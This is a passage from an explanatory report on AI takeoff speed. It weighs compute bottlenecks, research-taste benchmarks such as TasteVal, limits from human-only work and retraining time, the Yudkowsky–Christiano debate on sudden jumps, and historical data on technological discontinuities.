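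Sceptics answer that the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive in small tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. The other was a better division of compute between larger models and more training data.

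Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, compares the efficiency of a modern transformer with that of an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives more than 20,000 times. A company that judged the transformer by the smallest test alone would have greatly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

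The example only partly supports the sceptics. The two measured runs were tiny by frontier standards, but together they were enough to show that the transformer's advantage was growing. The figure of 20,000 is also a prediction from small experiments, since no LSTM run in the study used more than 10^17 calculations. Trusting it therefore means accepting a good deal of extrapolation.

The finding is a bigger problem for estimates of r. If the two changes brought large gains only because companies kept building larger training runs, some of the progress credited to new ideas actually came from more chips. Software progress could then slow when the stock of chips stops growing, however many AI researchers a company has. Ho points out that this can't fully explain AI progress, because AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better training data more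 likely explains the gains in that period.

### Making each experiment cheaper

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. Forethought argues that this undermines the original objection, because the number of experiments is no longer fixed.

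If doubling efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of useful experiments, F doubles whatever the value of σ, because neither input gets scarcer relative to the other. The loop then accelerates whenever r is above 1, even if labour can't replace experiments at all.

Sceptics reply that experiments on models at past levels of capability may not help improve future models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute of an experiment and of a frontier training run by the same factor. With the same hardware, a company can therefore run more experiments at past levels of capability, but no more near the frontier.

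Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were the limit, software progress should have slowed, because the number of them the world can run has been falling for a decade. It sees no sign of such a slowdown. The number has fallen because frontier training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest a fall of very roughly a quarter each year, with training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold.

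This is good evidence against a strict limit on the number of such experiments worldwide. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because they have been taking a growing share of the chips and may have been able to keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before. If many gains came from larger training runs, measured software progress could also have stayed fast while good experiments became scarcer.

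### Choosing experiments better

A company can also get more from its chips by choosing experiments more carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, which included choosing training data and improving an existing model. The AI model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A second AI, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with up to 40 hours of computing time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions. The study compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

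The score is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a result, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for a year and applied to all AI research, researchers with the same chips would reach a given result in a sixteenth of the time. Sixteen times as many chips would not have the same effect, because they would allow more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results.

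Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace computing power. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient. The range of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain, but replacing computing power with thinking is the kind of substitution that σ describes.

They then applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15% more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since December 2025, each point has added about that much to the value of experiment compute. In a company where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, better choices of experiments could bring the loop close to the threshold, even before counting the gains in AI labour. This result depends heavily on full automation. If a third of the budget still pays human researchers,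 the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of it.

The sceptics' main answer is that TasteVal consists of the very experiments whose usefulness is disputed. Its tasks fit on one chip and have quick, clear scores, while a company trying to improve a frontier model often has to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Unlike the strongest human experts, the models also seldom repeated a run to check whether an improvement was luck.

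The fast trend also concerns the time models take to reach a given score. Their final scores after the full 40 hours have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human solutions. This is therefore better evidence about what such tasks reward than about a difference between people and AI.

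AI has done less well in other tests. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five AI agents a limited computing budget to divide among experiments of different sizes, on five tasks in training language models. The agents struggled to choose informative experiments and to turn the results into evidence about what would work at larger scale. That study dates from May, though, and if Jaffe and Sherburn's trend has held, the leading models have become at least twice as efficient since then.

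TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. The result suggests that AI is better at working through a given problem than at recognising a promising one, although the experts' choices may not always be right.

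### Where Forethought and Epoch AI disagree

Forethought wrote its paper partly in reply to Epoch AI. Economists estimate that σ between labour and capital is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and Epoch argued that a similar value in AI research would make a software intelligence explosion fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought calculates that, with equal weights, such a value would limit software progress to about six times today's pace.

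Forethought finds this limit implausible because it expects trillions of superintelligent researchers to achieve more than a sixfold speed-up on today's chips. They could stop failing experiments early, improve every layer of the software and come up with far better ideas. A factory has fewer such opportunities. The economic estimates also typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Forethought concludes that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

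These arguments give better reasons to reject the manufacturing figure than to accept a higher one. Forethought says the difference between 0.83 and 1 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour gives about 10 times the output at 0.83 and 32 times at 1. The weights also affect the ceiling, which at σ = 0.83 is 32 times today's pace with equal weights but about 8 times if compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate.

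Epoch's more recent position, in Ho's article, is less definite. Ho's best guess is that software has been improving about tenfold a year, faster than most estimates of r assume, which makes an explosion more likely, but changes that help only at large scale make it less likely. He calls the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find a way around it. METR researchers who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues also don't consider the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming.

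Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% after allowing for limits on compute. It defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Davidson wasn't sure that he and Epoch disagreed about the outcome, but they do disagree about how a shortage of chips would affect AI research. Forethought expects researchers to switch to whichever approach needs the least compute, so a shortage would stop them only if it blocked every approach. Ho worries that past progress may have depended on ever larger training runs, in which case the historical record can't show how fast software would improve without them.

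## Hard-to-automate work and slow steps

Even a company with plenty of chips can't speed up every part of its research by adding AI researchers. Some tasks may still need a person, and some steps, such as training a large model, take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

### The arithmetic of the slowest part

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project, 100 times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 0.9 days of AI work and 10 days of human work, so it runs about 9 times faster. If AI does 99% of the work, the project takes about two days and runs about 50 times faster. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law.

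| Share of the work AI does | AI 100 times as fast | AI 10,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If a project would take people 100 days and AI can do 90% of the work 100 times faster than they can, the AI needs about a day and people need 10 days for the rest. Making the AI another 100 times faster would barely help. If the AI can do 99.9% of the work, it still needs about a day, but people need only a tenth of a day, so a faster AI would help a great deal.

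These ceilings already include the gain from moving researchers onto the remaining work. If a tenth of the work needs people and all of a company's researchers do only that tenth, they can get through ten times as much, which gives the ceiling of 10.

The ceiling rises if extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. For example, a company might run many more tests instead of asking an expert which ones are worth running. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can also describe this if it measures how easily one research task can replace another. The ceiling is then 1 ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ)). If the human-only share is a tenth, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0 and about 370 when σ is 0.61.

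### When the human share keeps shrinking

The table treats the human share as fixed, but AI keeps taking over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out the conditions under which progress could keep accelerating even if people always have some of the work to do. The analysis assumes that the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

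In this model, better AI technology, A, has two effects. AI can do more kinds of task, so the human-only share shrinks. It also does each task with less computing power, so the same chips supply more AI labour:

human-only share = A^(−μ)

AI labour = c × Z × A^η

Z is the stock of chips and c is a constant. μ (mu) and η (eta) measure how strongly each effect responds to better technology. Combining them with Jones's equation gives two conditions for lasting acceleration:

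efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is that r is above 1 for the efficiency of running AI. The capability condition is that the ceiling set by human work rises fast enough. Progress accelerates in the long run if and only if both conditions hold. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the growing AI workforce is eventually held up by work that only people can do. In the opposite case, the company has to spread much the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

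Tadepalli estimates the two numbers by comparing each side's growth rate with that of research effort. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

The human-only share is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it released only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needed people.

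About 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better software and the rest from more computing power. If we count only the software part, the share of work that only humans can do falls each year to less than a third of what it was the year before. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research then rises about 20-fold a year, far faster than research effort, and the capability returns are 3.45.

On these figures, both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition only barely does. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both held 49% of the time. In another 37%, there was no lasting acceleration because the efficiency condition alone failed, and in 7% because the capability condition alone failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

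The efficiency figure matters most, and existing estimates of it range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. The highest is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI rather than training it. Using it alone would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.36. But it covers only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli's average of four estimates is a reasonable compromise.

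The capability figure may be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but some research judgements take an expert little time and are still hard for AI. It also assumes that the pattern in METR's 96 timed tasks extends to projects lasting months. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even when both conditions hold.

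The model could be too pessimistic in other ways. In it, AI never takes over the last human task, and better-than-human research judgement only makes the same task cheaper to do. If AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, progress could accelerate more than the model allows.

### Partial automation across the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model partial automation in an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software can help design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

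*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, estimates that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production, because returns have diminished more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

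Under the slowest-part arithmetic, automating 13% of the work could make the whole at most 15% faster. This limit doesn't apply to the 13% result, which is based on σ being 1. If AI then does 10,000 times as much of the automated work, total output rises by a factor of 10,000^0.13, or about 3.3. Adding more AI labour keeps raising output without limit, though each addition helps less than the last.

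Davidson and colleagues themselves think that tasks only people can do are an important limit. When these tasks hold back the rest, each added AI worker raises output less, and growth gradually slows. They also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this, much as in Tadepalli's model. The 13% figure is therefore best read as showing how much the result depends on σ. Even in the version without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

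In a second scenario, which fits AI research better, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth would then become infinite within six years. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and it includes growth in hardware and investment, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce an explosion.

### Research tasks that still look hard

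Choosing what to work on is the clearest candidate for a task that could continue to need people. The best model trailed human researchers on TASTE, the test of choosing between AI safety proposals. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is small, so luck can easily move a score by five points, but the rerun gives no sign that this skill improves automatically as models get better at other things.

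The task is hard for people too. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on answers, then kept only the answers in which the researchers were strongly confident. Without these two steps, other experienced researchers agreed with the chosen answers only 53% of the time. The test may therefore cover the easier cases, and it may partly measure shared opinion instead of knowledge about which projects would succeed.

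*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, rather than relying only on opinions. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available up to 2025. They proposed the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A different approach isn't necessarily worse, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models weren't simply finding good ideas that people had missed. The comparison somewhat favors the human papers, because they had gone through a full research project while the AI proposals were only plans.

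Knowing when to abandon an idea may be just as hard to automate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they didn't respond to feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed.

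AI probably does better on TasteVal partly because TasteVal has clear scores. Salvaggio points out that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. This training works well for code but helps less with deciding which questions are worth asking. Ord also raises the possibility that AI could improve enormously on checkable tasks and level off elsewhere.

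AI's research judgement is currently weak, but there is no strong reason to think it will stay weak. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes predicted more accurately than people which research ideas would work, or which next step was worth taking. Companies can also eventually measure whether an idea worked, so they could use their records of past experiments to train AI in research judgement.

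The effect of hard-to-automate work on speed depends on how much of the total work it makes up. If choosing directions and abandoning failed ones takes a twentieth of researchers' time, leaving those jobs to people limits the speed-up to 20-fold when σ is 0. That would still be faster than any progress so far.

### Work that has to happen in order

Full automation would remove the need to wait for people, but a company still couldn't do all its research at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat the process several times.

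Jones's equation leaves out this limit. It accounts for duplicated work, but still allows progress at any speed given enough researchers. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. In Trammell's model, useful research effort instead depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results.

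Automation would probably bring a large one-off improvement in this technology. AI systems doing research can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

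After that improvement, the result depends on how quickly teams of AI researchers learn to use more members. If this ability grows at least as fast as the workforce, the usual forecasts hold. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If it grows more slowly than both, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

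Nobody has measured which of these is true for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He thinks automation will probably still lead to a technological explosion, but that estimates of r alone can't show when.

### Why the length of each round matters

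Steps that take a fixed time also affect the mathematics of runaway growth. Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to finish building a better AI before that AI can help with research. Ord uses "generation time" for the length of one cycle of building an AI and using it to help develop the next.

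Suppose the loop is so strong that capability rises in each round by the square of its current level. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, these four rounds take a year. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after half a round, or about six weeks.

If every round takes the same amount of time, growth can be far faster than exponential but never infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A vertical asymptote (growth to infinity by a particular date) would require infinitely many rounds before that date, so rounds would have to keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

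The time each round takes would also have to shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take six months. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total has no limit. The first ten rounds take about nine months, and the first thousand take nearly two years.

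If the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Ord shows that adding a single point to capability each round would be enough to produce a vertical asymptote, as long as nothing caps the total.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that the generation time, the length of each round of AI improvement, can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible path in which progress starts out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher speed, and finally levels off as the AI approaches the limits of software or hardware. In Burtsev's model, the length of the development cycle similarly limits how quickly gains can build on each other when research is very productive.

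Takeoff could be fast even without an asymptote. If each round doubles efficiency, three-month rounds give a 16-fold increase in a year, and one-month rounds give about 4,000-fold. A growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% a month also doesn't show that an asymptote is coming, because a steady rise of this kind never leads to infinite growth in a finite time.

### The retraining problem

For AI research, the most important slow step is probably training a new model from scratch, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. In the earlier calculation with r = 1.9, the tenth doubling of efficiency took only 0.7 months. To keep up with that pace, a new model that arrived only every three months would have to bring more than four doublings at once. Between new models, the company would be doing research with an older one, so progress would fall behind the formula.

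A company can avoid some of this delay by improving the model it already has. It can give the model better tools and instructions, or post-training, which is further training after the main run. It can also find more efficient ways to run the model, which immediately gives the company more AI researchers. Ord notes that an AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that the gains probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

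The company could also shorten its training runs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better model in the same time. The company could also split a larger gain between the two. If efficiency rises fourfold, it could halve the length of the run and still use twice as much effective compute.

Repeating this five times would cut a three-month run to about three days and give the final model 32 times the effective compute. Efficiency would have to rise about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, which took 30 months at r = 1.2 in the earlier calculation. Retraining would therefore slow the takeoff but not necessarily stop it.

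Trammell points out that training consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. The same limit applies to experiments, and a company also needs time to test each new model. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far any of the workarounds can go, and they found no direct evidence on how much slow steps limit AI progress.

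If each round of training takes three months and models don't improve in between, making a year of progress every month would require each new model to add three years of progress at the old pace. That would be hard, but much less so if companies can keep improving models between training runs. The time needed for retraining is a strong argument against a takeoff lasting days, but a weaker one against a takeoff lasting a year or two.

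### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Companies first have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people and institutions have to learn to use them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Safety testing and regulation slow the process further in areas such as medicine.

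This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for AI research. Chan and colleagues describe that research as mostly digital, with many clear measures of success. AI companies understand their own work, have detailed data about it and gain a large advantage over competitors from automating it. They don't need to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt a new model before using it to develop the next one.

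AI companies still depend on the outside world for some of their training data. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of new internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, an AI might have to wait for cells to grow before it can check an answer. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it masters fields where feedback is slow.

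A superhuman AI also would not immediately transform other technologies. It might still have to wait for scientific experiments, new supply chains and official approval. A fast takeoff in AI research could therefore happen alongside the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in most of the economy.

Slow change in the wider world isn't always reassuring, because it can delay protection more than harm. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI speeding up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to patients one at a time.

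## Whether a sudden jump could come without a feedback loop

AI could also leap ahead without a feedback loop if human researchers found one missing ingredient. In Bostrom's formula, effort would stay the same while resistance fell sharply. Takeoff could then end before AI had done any useful research, and estimates of r wouldn't help predict it.

### One insight or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the few insights behind general intelligence and overtake everyone else. Hanson expected intelligence to consist of many parts and a great deal of knowledge. He thought many groups would build these and trade or copy each other's improvements, so no single project would get far ahead.

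Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which he analysed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The two species split only a few million years ago, so evolution probably made few changes to the brain's basic design. Yet chimpanzees can't do even a tenth of what it took humans to reach the Moon. Yudkowsky later argued that natural selection had favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit their rivals, and that the same brains could also build nuclear power stations (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). A small change to a design can therefore bring new abilities in many fields at once.

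Christiano replies, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that chimpanzees were under little selection for making tools, doing science or building up a culture. Simple changes that would have helped with these could therefore go unused for millions of years, just as a carmaker that cared only about comfort might ignore a cheap way to double a car's top speed. AI developers want useful systems, so they would adopt such a change as soon as they found it. Christiano accepts that his reply is somewhat weaker for differences between ordinary people and geniuses, because evolution did select humans for some of these skills.

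A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* narrows the disagreement to whether human developers would overlook simple, powerful changes. Christiano's reply explains why evolution missed such changes, but a developer can want a useful system without knowing where to look for them.

The comparison also can't show how fast a jump in AI would be. Yudkowsky notes that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, an instant by evolutionary standards, and suggests that the equivalent for AI might be a month. The history of evolution gives no basis for converting one timescale to the other. Humans also owe much of their power to knowledge built up over thousands of generations, and language models already start with a large part of it.

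### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano's case for gradual progress is partly economic. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have paid for a less capable AI that still transformed the world, and its owner would have made enormous profits for six months. Likewise, if general intelligence is valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive version to get it early, so the first general AI should be fairly weak.

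Economic history offers some support for expecting gradual growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that British economic output followed a smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution.

Yudkowsky disputes the inference that a slightly worse design will have only a slightly smaller effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes didn't fly at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got 10% of its transactions. Even if a weaker version does come first, as Christiano assumes, it may come only a few hours earlier, which would leave no time to respond.

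These examples show that jumps are possible, but not that they are common. Language models have developed much more as Christiano expected: companies sold each version while they worked on a better one, and the income helped pay for more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Christiano's argument is weakest for a technology whose early versions are worth nothing to buyers, because nobody would have a reason to fund or sell them.

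### A brain-like learning method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects such a technology. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that researchers will eventually replace them with AI that learns as the brain does. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all use more or less the same learning method. The method can't be too complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Yet this one design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple method has yet to be found.

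Once AI of this kind does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He expects the change to take at most two years and thinks it might even happen within a week, during a single training run. AI could speed up the last part by doing research itself, but Byrnes thinks takeoff would be very fast even without this.

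He attributes the lack of warning to language models learning mainly by imitating human text. This makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits how far they can go beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would instead have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Until it was nearly at human level, language models would do almost everything better, so few people would notice it or pay for it. Its developers could then quickly take it beyond human level by making it larger, running it faster and making many copies.

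Byrnes also challenges believers in gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let this AI do impressive work but still prevent superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one, but that is weak evidence, since nobody yet knows how such an AI would work.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that computing needs could be an obstacle to a sudden jump. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap could take a long time. A company with a huge data centre could then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method would be quick to exploit. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but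 they took many years of research. Their history supports both Yudkowsky's view that the core could be simple and Hanson's view that making it work would take many contributions.

Developers could also combine an early brain-like AI with a language model, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder learning, because someone who automatically repeated everything they heard would learn less than someone who asked what it meant. Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat, since training them on code also improves their work in other areas.

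Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what Go shows. During one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in roughly 25 hours. But Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes compares language models to the older programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison doesn't fit Byrnes's own forecast, because it suggests that weaker AI would already be doing much of the work people do, and that brain-like AI would overtake it over a year or two using vast amounts of computing power.

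Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Training runs have recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the increase would take about two to four years. But if the AI started on one graphics card, a large company could supply 300 times as much computing immediately. Much of the suddenness in Byrnes's forecast depends on his guess that training will need only about one gaming graphics card, which he bases largely on his own views about what the brain computes.

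Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, rather than become independent researchers. That now looks doubtful, since Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts in the TasteVal study. Language models could still fail to reach superintelligence. But they are now more likely to help find whatever replaces them, and in that case the jump would be part of the feedback loop.

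A new method could also arrive fairly soon. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten article *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb that the next breakthrough has a 50% chance of arriving within as much time as has passed since the last one. The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so an equally important advance has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander doesn't expect a jump, because he thinks companies will switch methods only when language models stop improving, and that progress will then continue at the same rate.

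The article gives little reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate. Alexander himself notes that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they now have the chips to train a model the size of a human brain. With a new method, they could skip those years, which is a reason to expect faster progress than last time.

### How often technologies have jumped

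AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out how common sudden jumps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the performance of chess programs. The group chose many of these trends because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so the results can't show how often an ordinary trend jumps.

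The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. It extended the past trend, as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated when that trend would have reached the new record. For example, if a speed record had been rising by 1 km/h a year and a new vehicle beat it by 151 km/h after one year, the jump counted as 150 years of progress. Grace also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

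Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a new kind of superconductor. About 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump, which is at best an upper limit for technology in general. On average, each trend had one about every thousand years, or a 1% chance in any decade.

Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That added another eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and other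 ways of extending the trend give more than 3,000.

The jump from TNT to nuclear weapons was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* explains that a chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could have built a nuclear weapon only slightly better than TNT. If general intelligence needs several parts that are useless separately, it could appear just as suddenly.

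However, early atomic bombs brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, they cost about $16,800 for each tonne of TNT they could replace, excluding the cost of developing them in the Manhattan Project. TNT cost about $10,500 a tonne. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb. It still partly supports Christiano, whose argument applies more to value for money than to power per kilogram. But gradual progress in cost doesn't rule out a sudden change in who holds power, because a country facing an enemy with nuclear weapons is threatened whatever those weapons cost.

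Other jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI could similarly get better at parts of a research project for years, then suddenly start finishing whole projects without help.

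The size of a jump can depend heavily on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend is extended using straight lines and exponential curves. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and with a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

AI itself has produced little evidence of large jumps. Chess programs improved so steadily that Grace found it notable when one was four years ahead of the trend in 2008. AlexNet, the program that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Jumps were also more common in individual features of products, such as size, than in other measures. This makes a jump in AI's overall ability, which companies are working hard to improve, seem slightly less likely.

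The survey is less reassuring about the jumps that matter for takeoff. It counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, but AI now improves so quickly that a two-year jump could have enormous effects. Grace also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. A jump could therefore be the start of a faster trend rather than a one-off gain.

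### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

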